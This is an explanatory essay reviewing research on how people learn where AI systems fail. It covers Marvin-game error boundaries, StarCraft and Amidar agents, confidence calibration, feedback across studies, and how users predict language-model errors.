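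The researchers built a weakness into the AI that made it perform badly in about a third of the waves. In certain situations it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One rule made it fail if there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

The rule "an enemy in the bottom left and an odd number of marines" is one conjunction with two literals in Bansal and colleagues' form, just like "red and square". But players of Marvin's game see colour and shape on every object, whereas a StarCraft player has little reason to notice whether the number of marines is odd. That number also changes whenever a marine dies, so the AI could start to fail in the middle of a wave. The rule gets longer if a player thinks in exact numbers of marines. For a group of up to five, she would need three conjunctions: an enemy in the bottom left and one marine,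 or three, or five.

Parsimony therefore depends on the vocabulary of the person learning the rule. Bansal and colleagues recognize this, and chose their logical form partly because any other choice would require more assumptions about how people represent the error boundary.

Druce and colleagues recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of StarCraft experience, which may have hindered them because commercial game AI performs as players expect nearly all the time. After a few conspicuous failures, some participants decided that the study's AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it, an extreme over-generalisation given that it did well in about two thirds of the waves. Others explained the failures as they would a person's, saying that the AI was "scared of the big enemies" or that it got overwhelmed. Some rejected accurate explanations of its behaviour because no human would fail in that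 way.

The researchers found no evidence that players' mental models or scores improved significantly while they used the AI without explanations. Both improved after a guided session with a tool that explained the AI's actions, and many players then began moving their own units to lure enemies out of the quarter where the AI failed. Players always got the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The result without explanations is more relevant here, since players did not readily learn a short, strict rule that decided a third of the waves just by playing.

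Some systems may not fail according to any rule that a user could learn. Druce and colleagues trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies, using DQN, an early method of deep reinforcement learning. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. But its score fell sharply whenever the researchers removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player to another place, even though these changes did not make the game harder. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met in training and had not learned a general way of choosing moves. Its failures depended on how closely a situation resembled its training, which a user cannot see. Another method, PPO, coped better with new situations, but all the methods they tested did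 poorly when the test differed from the training.

### Which errors people notice

A user can't learn from an error that she doesn't notice. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studied an automated aid that gave imperfect advice on avoiding collisions in a drone simulation. Such an aid can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. According to the paper, earlier research had found that the two kinds of error have different effects on whether people act on an alarm and whether they stay passive when there isn't one. It remained unclear whether people trust one kind of faulty aid less or simply notice one kind of error more easily. This matters for learning because a pattern of conspicuous errors may be easier to recognise than an equally regular pattern of errors that go unnoticed.

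People might also use a task's difficulty to predict errors. If an AI fails only on difficult tasks, users have a rough rule for its errors before they start. Anthis and colleagues asked 577 people to use an AI for generating diagrams. The AI failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less after they had seen more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people used the AI, not whether they could predict its errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future research should vary how easily people can learn the pattern.

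*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The evidence on the effects of parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality therefore still comes largely from Marvin.

### Is a less accurate model sometimes the better choice?

Based on their results, Bansal and colleagues recommend building systems whose error boundaries are parsimonious and have little stochasticity. Between two models of about equal accuracy, they recommend the one with less stochastic errors. If that model is slightly less accurate, they would weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes users would avoid by learning its errors. They expect that giving up a negligible amount of accuracy can often bring a larger gain for the team. Druce and colleagues go further and suggest that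 a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one with complicated behaviour.

The payoffs of the Marvin game show how large the advantage could be. Suppose one version of Marvin is right 80% of the time and the player has fully learned the strict rule its errors follow. She accepts its advice on the 80% of objects it gets right and earns 3.2 cents a round. Another version errs at random, so she can only accept everything or nothing. Accepting everything earns 20*p* − 16 cents a round, where *p* is its accuracy, so this version would have to be right 96% of the time to earn her as much.

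That calculation assumes the player has learned the whole rule. The doctor in the earlier example is right 85% of the time on her own and works with an AI that fails on a recognisable fifth of her patients. If she spots a share *q* of its errors and never overrides it needlessly, the team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.17*q*. The hospital could instead buy a model that is right 90% of the time but whose errors have no visible pattern, and she could accept all its answers. The first model is the better choice only if she spots more than about 59% of its errors. If she spots half, the team is right 88.5% of the time.

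Choosing a less accurate model is therefore easiest to justify when users can plausibly learn its errors, which means few features, frequent feedback and a rule in terms they already use. Most players of Stall Catchers couldn't say which type of vessel the assistant got wrong more often, and most StarCraft players would probably never have thought of counting marines. Neither Bansal and colleagues' experiments on error patterns nor the StarCraft study compared a more accurate model with complicated errors to a less accurate one with simple errors, so the advice is inferred from the effects of each property.

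These properties may also conflict. Bansal and colleagues note that making an error boundary more parsimonious might make it more stochastic. For example, if a designer replaces two narrow groups of errors with one broad one, users have a shorter rule to remember but more exceptions to it. The researchers propose building these properties into a model's training, either as part of the objective or as constraints, but they had not yet developed a method for doing so.

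Developers can sometimes change the kinds of errors an AI makes instead of giving up accuracy. The three Stall Catchers assistants made different kinds of errors but were equally accurate, and developers can often produce such differences by changing the threshold at which a model reports a positive result. A developer who knows which cases users judge well can shift the errors towards those cases, where users are more likely to catch them whether or not they learn the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that users might cope with a slightly more complex error boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the AI's errors as they worked.

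## Do people learn where an AI fails by watching it succeed and fail?

Players of the Marvin game have to work out when Marvin is wrong from its successes and failures alone. On average their regret fell over the rounds, so they did learn something. Bansal and colleagues also published the record of one player who had a fairly easy version of the game. Each object had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She still needed about 45 rounds to learn this.

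Early on, she accepted Marvin's verdict on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its verdicts on small blue circles and lost money on several before she started overriding those too. Then she accepted its verdict on another small red circle and lost again. She began overriding Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour, only after that loss.

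Someone who knew that the rule involved exactly two features could have found it much sooner, from one error and two correct answers. The first loss leaves three possible rules: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. If Marvin is then right about a small red square and a large red circle, only "small and circular" is left.

The player had no such hint, and her choices suggest that she took each loss to apply to only one kind of object. She also seems to have learned little from the rounds in which Marvin was right. Memorising exceptions works in a game with only a few kinds of object, but it works badly for a doctor, because no two of her patients are alike and she has to decide which similarities matter. The researchers inferred the player's beliefs from her clicks, so they may have missed rules that she considered and dropped.

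In a large online study, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities. Knowing the AI may have helped them win, or good players may also be good at judging their partners.

### Expecting one general ability

People have expectations about an AI before they see it work, and these affect what they learn from watching it. Kelly and colleagues measured such expectations by asking people to estimate scores on sets of 12 trivia questions. Participants who never learned the real scores expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they thought they had themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more.

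Other participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than the more accurate people, although the researchers had chosen AIs and people with about the same accuracy.

To find out what abilities people attributed to the AI, the researchers used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a score depends on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions:

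score of person *i* on set *j* = *f*(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ).

Here *a*ᵢ is the person's ability, *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the set, and *f* turns the difference into a number of correct answers from 0 to 12, with some random noise. Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, but they can estimate both when many people answer many sets. Kelly and colleagues applied the same formula to participants' beliefs, with *a* as the ability a participant attributes to the AI and *d* as how hard she thinks the set is for it.

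They then compared two models of these beliefs, one that gave the AI a single ability for all questions and one that gave it a separate ability for each of the four topics. They fitted both to participants' earlier estimates and used them to predict the last four. The four-ability model predicted slightly better, so participants had noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. Converted from the paper's log scores, the single-ability model gave a typical probability of about 16% to the exact score a participant chose, and the four-ability model about 18%. Guessing at random among the 13 possible scores would give about 8%.

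Participants also expected the AI's abilities to be much more similar across topics than another person's, although the real abilities of the AIs and the people varied about equally. The effect was clearest among participants who worked with less accurate AIs. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had on average already been too low. By the last round, their estimates differed by topic, but by less than the real scores did.

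Some of this caution is reasonable. By the last round, participants had seen only three scores for each topic, and an AI that gets half its answers right will often, by chance, score two questions above or below its average on a set of 12. A careful statistician would also pull each topic's estimate towards the overall average. But participants did this more for AIs than for people with similar scores, so they seem to have believed that an AI has something like general intelligence. A user with that belief will trust an AI too much on its weak topics and too little on its strong ones.

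When participants without feedback thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to do worse on it too. But they predicted about the same score for the AI regardless of how well they thought they had done.

The experiment took place in January 2023, and language models have since become much better at trivia. Today's users might therefore overrate an AI less on this task, or even underrate it. This improvement does not show whether users still expect an AI that does well in one area to do well in others.

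### The signs of error that people notice

People also had trouble using topic in a more recent experiment. In Han and colleagues' speech translation study, 45 participants each worked through 16 French passages and decided which machine-translated sentences a professional should redo. Translation errors led to a wrong answer in 11 of the passages but not in the other 5.

Regret fell over the session overall, but the change varied with participants' French. The 18 people with intermediate French improved fastest. The 14 fluent speakers improved more slowly, possibly because they did well from the start. The 13 with basic French sent more and more sentences to the translator and did worse. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the scoring rules, since participants who realized that each request lost them points would make fewer requests even if they had learned nothing about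 the translator.

The researchers sorted the errors into four groups to see which ones people learned to catch. Regret fell fastest for incomplete or unnatural English and for errors caused by noisy audio or similar-sounding words. It hardly changed for rare words and names, but people with basic or intermediate French already had little regret there, so they were probably wary of names from the start. Errors related to the topic caused the most regret, and participants improved little on them. The system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science, and participants knew every passage would be about one or the other.

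Han and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to recognise a passage's topic when nothing on the screen named it. Alternatively, participants may have recognised the topic but never thought to connect it with the errors, much as StarCraft players had no reason to count marines. When asked what they had learned to look for, participants most often mentioned unnaturally literal translation. Users can spot this in the output without knowing which inputs are difficult, but it does not help them catch a translation that reads well and is wrong.

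Two thirds of the participants saw extra information. One group saw the system's transcription of the French audio, and another saw highlights on the parts of the translation that a separate program had marked as errors.

| What participants saw | Final score, basic French | Final score, intermediate | Final score, fluent | Final score, all | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
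| Audio and translation only | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcription added | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Marked errors added | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Transcriptions seem to have helped intermediate speakers most. Someone who can read some French can compare the transcription with the audio, see that the system misheard a word, and learn why the translation went wrong. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcriptions, and Han and colleagues suggest that these speakers listened less carefully when they could read instead.

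People who saw marked errors got the most questions right but had the lowest scores, because they often paid to replace any highlighted sentence. They could do this without learning anything about the translator. The highlights were also better than most real users could get, since the marking program had a correct English text.

Each proficiency group's figure in the table comes from only four to seven people. Han and colleagues report that their key results are statistically significant, but one or two unusually good players could still account for much of a gap like the one between 71.0 and 54.2. The overall advantage of transcriptions was about 3 points over 16 passages, each worth up to about 9 points.

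### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Some systems report how confident they are in each answer. Users could use this to judge where a system is likely to fail, but the reported confidence is often too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

In one study, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. Each person did this 50 times. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every version.

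| Version of the AI | Best rule | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed confidence | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

An ideal judge could reach 97%. People got fairly close with the first three versions, and by the end they did as well with an overconfident AI as with the standard one. They did much worse when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of participants were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the others. The rule was not longer than the other rules, but it contradicted what people believed at the start.

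Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the participant believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Her baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers her belief at every level of confidence, and *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If *w* is negative, she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. After each trial, she compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with *v*, and changes *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference. The change in *w* also depends on how far the AI's confidence was from 50%.

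A participant with roughly average starting values, *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.69, who faces the overconfident AI would believe that it has an 89% chance of being right when it reports 90% confidence. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this version, an error would lower that belief to about 82%, while a correct answer would raise it only to about 92%. The error would have the larger effect because she did not expect it. It would also lower her belief about answers with 50% confidence, from 65% to 55%.

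Whether people adjust their baseline trust in an AI faster after its errors or after its correct answers depends on whether the AI is overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers, because people were surprised when the AI expressed low confidence and was right. Changes in people's sensitivity to the AI's confidence followed the opposite pattern with both AIs. These rates are estimates from a model that matched people's judgements on 75% of trials, so they describe the average pattern better than any one person's reasoning.

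In the reversed version, the people who learned and those who didn't started with similar beliefs, but the learners changed their minds faster about what confidence meant. After an error by the AI, the estimated learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among the rest, who ended up treating confidence as almost irrelevant. Those participants kept missing one-cent bonuses they could have earned by simply reversing how they interpreted the AI's confidence, but nobody had told them that high confidence might be a bad sign.

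The setting made learning easy in other ways. There was one clue, feedback was immediate, and each participant saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. Participants also had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's, because the animation gave them no basis for forming one.

### Feedback across many experiments

Marvin's players and the participants in *Learning to Trust* learned the right answer after each case, which is called *outcome feedback*. Most experiments on people working with AI do not provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases.

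Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI accounted for the differences between studies. Berger and colleagues then asked whether feedback did.

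They measured *synergy*, the difference between the team's performance and that of the better partner alone, as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.3 means that the team did better by about 0.3 standard deviations. The 74 studies provided 370 such measurements.

| Studies | Measurements | Estimated synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
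| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clearly worse team performance when users got no feedback, and with better performance when they did, though the interval for the second estimate includes zero. The estimated difference between the two was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

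Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability. This is plausible. A user who sees an explanation that highlights the word "amazing" in a hotel review can't tell from that alone whether to trust the AI's verdict more or less. If she finds out the right answer each time, she may notice that verdicts based on such words are often wrong.

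The evidence for this interpretation is weak. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions. This rules out some other causes, but not ones that nobody recorded. The 24 measurements with both explanations and feedback also come from at most 10 studies.

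Higher synergy would not prove that users had better mental models either, because feedback can also teach them the task. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, separate a user's understanding of the subject from her awareness of how her abilities and the AI's complement each other. They list performance feedback among the things that shape such mental models.

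Tracking performance over time would help to separate these. Only 3 of the 10 studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies for which they had case-level data. People learned to follow the AI when it was the better judge in tasks that gave them informative signals, but not in tasks that didn't.

### Errors too rare to learn from

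A user can learn about errors only if she sees some. If an AI has probability *e* of being wrong on each case, independently of the others, the chance that she sees no error in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 74% of users will see no error in 30 cases, the median length of the studies that Berger and colleagues examined.

| Error rate | Users who see no error in 30 cases | Users who see two or more | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
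|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 21% | 45% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.04% | 2,995 |

A user must see at least two errors before she can look for what they have in common, and the Marvin player needed more than two to learn a rule with two conditions. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, only about one user in 28 will see two or more errors in her first 30 cases. If those errors all fall in a group that makes up 5% of cases, the AI is wrong on a fifth of that group. The user will meet one or two cases from the group in her first 30 and will probably see the AI get them right.

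Experiments on learning where an AI fails use AIs that fail often. The AI in *Learning to Trust* was wrong half the time, 11 of the 16 passages in the translation experiment contained a damaging error, and the StarCraft AI did badly in a third of the waves. These rates make sense for an experiment that has to finish in under an hour, but they create unusually good conditions for learning. As a system improves, its users get less practice at recognising its failures.

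For many tasks this does not matter much, because someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 99% of the time will rarely go wrong. It matters when a single error causes a large loss. Suppose accepting correct advice in the Marvin game still earned 4 cents, but accepting wrong advice cost $10. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a player who accepts everything would lose about 6 cents a round on average. Yet 74% of these players would finish 30 rounds without a loss, $1.20 ahead, and would have no reason to doubt the AI.

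### Outcomes that come late or never

Users can't learn from an AI's errors, even frequent ones, if they never find out that they were errors. This can happen when a chatbot's wrong answer reads as well as a right one. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the examples of college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking, where it may take years to find out whether a model was right. By then the user may have forgotten the case, or the developer may have replaced the model.

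Sometimes acting on a model's advice hides whether the advice was right. If a college follows a model's advice to reject an applicant, nobody finds out how the applicant would have done there. The admissions officer notices some of the students the model wrongly recommended, because they struggle, but never sees how the ones it wrongly rejected would have done. The officer might conclude that the model is too generous when it is actually too strict. More cases would not correct this impression, because the outcomes for rejected applicants would still be missing.

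Feedback on an AI's predictions can be noisy. A patient whom the classifier rated as low risk may return to hospital because of a car accident, and a patient at high risk may stay well by luck. Berger and colleagues, drawing on research about learning from experience, note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and timely and they can see the features that predict the outcome. If any of these conditions is missing, experience may teach them nothing.

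Early cases can also have a lasting influence. Kelly and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people whose first impression of a model was positive later predicted its performance more accurately. One possible reason is that a user who starts with a bad impression pays less attention to the AI or stops consulting it, and so misses the evidence that would change her mind. Likewise, some of the StarCraft players gave up on the AI after a few conspicuous failures. If this explanation is right, the order in which a user sees an AI's errors affects what she learns, even if the total number is the same.

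### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback on outcomes judge an AI partly by comparing its answers with their own on cases where they feel sure. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their partners again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, without ever learning which predictions were correct.

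Participants first judged 20 cases on which most people in an earlier pilot study had agreed and felt confident. That majority had been wrong on 6 of them. The researchers built three models that were each right on 14 of these cases but agreed with the majority on 8, 14 or all 20. Participants then judged 10 harder cases, on which all three models gave identical advice.

People who had seen more agreement in the first 20 cases followed the advice more in the last 10, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the model as more accurate and competent, although it was no better than the others.

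In this design, agreement can mislead participants about a model's accuracy. Suppose a participant gives the majority answer on all of the first 20 cases and assumes she is right. She counts no errors by the model that always agrees with her, although it makes 6. She counts 12 errors by the model that agrees with her on 8 cases, but only 6 of them are real. On the other 6, the model was right and she was wrong. She would trust this model less than the first, even though it could have corrected all of her mistakes.

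A user who judges an AI by whether it agrees with her confident answers learns nothing about the errors they share. When she is confident but wrong, she also counts the AI's correct answers as errors, and these are the cases where she most needs its help. The method works better if her confident answers are usually right, and Lu and Yin note that agreement can be a reasonable guide when the two judgements are independent.

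In a second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before judging the last 10. They followed the model more when its accuracy was 80%, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. The accuracy figure corrected the misleading impression but didn't show which cases the model got wrong.

A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without feedback. Confident disagreement reduced reliance among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no significant difference among those who had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure of. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat confident disagreement as a sign of obvious mistakes. The finding is less secure than the first two because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the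 participants to make the groups comparable.

### When the cases change

A user who has learned an AI's errors from good feedback can still misjudge where it will fail when the cases change. He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that models often perform differently on data unlike their training data, which makes feedback from one dataset an unreliable guide to another. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on models under *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of inputs.

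Suppose the doctor's classifier is right on 95% of older patients and 60% of younger ones, and 5% of her patients are young. It is right about 93% of the time overall, and among her first 30 patients she will probably see only one or two young ones. If she then moves to a clinic where half of the patients are young, the classifier's overall accuracy drops to about 78%, even though its accuracy for each age group is the same. Her earlier experience taught her almost nothing about younger patients, who now account for most of its errors. She would do better to start checking its advice again as if it were new to her, but she can do that only if she notices that her patients are different.

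## Why is it hard to guess where a language model will fail?

The objects on Marvin's assembly line had a few visible features, and a doctor's patients have records with the same entries, so users in both settings can look for combinations of known features where the AI makes errors. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text. A lawyer might ask one to summarise a contract, translate an email and work out a payment date. She could group these requests by topic, length, wording or the kind of reasoning they need, and the model's errors might follow any of these groupings or none. She also asks few questions of any one kind, so she has to guess how the model will do on the next question from how it did on other kinds.

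*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with addition. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to trust them with sums. Yet such a model might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and "3913 + 92 =" right. Many models also vary their answers between attempts, so the same wording can produce a wrong answer and then a right one.

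### Guessing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make such guesses the *human generalization function*. Suppose a person believes that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly with probability *b*(*x* | *f*). She then sees how it answers another question, *x*′, and her belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). The function describes the new belief, and the researchers studied how far it moves from the old one:

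change in belief = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*).

In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The survey did not name any model.

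For most random pairs of questions, learning whether the model got one right did not change anyone's guess about the other. For example, people would learn little about the model's arithmetic from a correct answer about a TV sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and asked about those more often. People's guesses follow regular enough patterns that BERT could predict fairly well which new pairs would change beliefs. It ranked a pair that did above a pair that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly.

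Many of these patterns would make sense if people were judging a human student. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A correct answer to an easy question about colours would hardly change what they expect on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong one would. One respondent explained a judgement by writing, "This question is just math, it should know".

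This kind of reasoning seems to work better for predicting how people will do than how language models will. In a smaller test on school chemistry and logic puzzles, respondents saw answers from both people and AI systems without being told which was which. When they were confident that a person would get the next question right, that person usually did better than a model they were equally confident about. The result is only suggestive, because the test covered two tasks and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

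In one of the study's examples, Llama-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. This made respondents more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

### When a better model serves people worse

Vafa and colleagues show that a model can answer every question another model can, and more, yet do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. A user who tries both might conclude that the first can do only arithmetic and the second can do all mathematics. If she then asks each model only the kinds of question she trusts it with, in equal numbers, the weaker model is always right and the stronger one is wrong a third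 of the time.

Whether she is worse off depends on how bad a mistake is. Say a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points. On one question of each kind, she earns 1 point with the weaker model and 2 − *c* with the stronger one. She does better with the stronger model if *c* is less than 1, and worse if it is more than 1.

To test this on real models, the researchers gave eight of them pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing the first answer. If *b* is the estimated belief and *y* is 1 when the model's second answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, each pair scores

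*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The score rises with a user's belief in right answers and her doubt about wrong ones. A larger α gives wrong answers more weight and corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score.

| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
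|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when users needed 50% or 90% confidence and worst when they needed 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. People who see a model answer one question well expect it to do well on others, including some it will get wrong.

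The differences in the last row are small, and the scoring method affects what they mean. When α is very large, the score comes almost entirely from wrong answers, and dividing it by the maximum gives the average doubt people had about those answers, regardless of how many there were. The scores imply that people gave the wrong answers of both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right, on average. If GPT-4 made half as many errors, someone who asked both models the same questions would accept about half as many wrong answers from GPT-4. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4's errors were as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models than it is that cautious users should prefer a weaker model.

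Respondents also saw only one earlier answer, whereas real users see many. The researchers expect people's guesses to change as they get to know language models better.

### Do errors fall where people expect difficulty?

A user who can't tell which features matter might expect a model to fail on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues tested how well this expectation holds for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and editing or reorganising text. The researchers found measures of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum, and converted them to the percentage of people expected to fail. They also wrote 15 versions of the instructions for each task.

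The models generally got fewer answers right on questions that people find harder, so difficulty was a useful clue to where they would fail. But the larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, still made mistakes on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, "it fails on hard questions" is a short rule with two-sided errors, and players of the Marvin game found that kind of boundary hardest to learn.

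Earlier models often avoided a question, for example by replying with something that was not an answer, which gave users a useful warning. Newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and people asked to check these answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

All of these models are old now. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but anecdotes can't show how common the problems are. More recent tests have had mixed results.

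Some studies find failures that human difficulty would not predict. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to find words that met spelling constraints. They missed "loll" and "illicit" 98% of the time, although more than 80% of people found these words. Both contain a doubled consonant, so the failures may follow a rule, but users are unlikely to think of it. The models also agreed more with one another than with people about which puzzles were hard, though the two comparisons used different units.

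Small changes in a task's wording can still make models fail. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for following slightly different versions of the same instruction. On instructions that set a word count, GPT-5 had 96% ordinary accuracy but scored 88% on the stricter measure, while the smaller Qwen3-32B dropped from 83% to 40%. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant detail to tasks from a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The drop was about 21 points on tasks that a model solved at least half the time without the detail. A user who had seen the model solve one of these tasks would reasonably expect it to succeed again.

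Asking the models which tasks were hard would not have helped much. The same study had each model rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded.

Other tests suggest that models are becoming easier to predict in some respects. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of sentence by difficulty and found that larger open-weight models' rankings were generally closer to people's. The main remaining difference was the models' particular trouble with garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, current models answered nearly every question correctly, and their few errors were concentrated in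 questions that needed Bayesian probability or involved changing scientific knowledge. Models from different developers gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. A geneticist could learn that pattern, though such patterns may be easier to find in a narrow field, where the questions are similar enough for an expert to group them.

These newer tests compare a model's performance with people's, or with its own under different wording. None of them repeats Vafa and colleagues' test by asking people what they expect a current model to get right.

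### What people do after seeing errors on easy tasks

If people judge an AI as they would a person, a mistake on an easy task should worry them more than one on a hard task. Anthis and colleagues expected this in their diagram experiment, partly because earlier studies had found that people rate an AI as less accurate after it fails at an easy task.

Participants first watched the AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks or loops. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants predicted each result and earned 10 cents when they were right. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. A random price determined whether they got to use it, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

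The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy tasks and 25 when on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bids also fell less with more errors than the error rates would suggest. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, and had not minded risk, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write a good prompt to earn the reward, and some may have doubted that they could.

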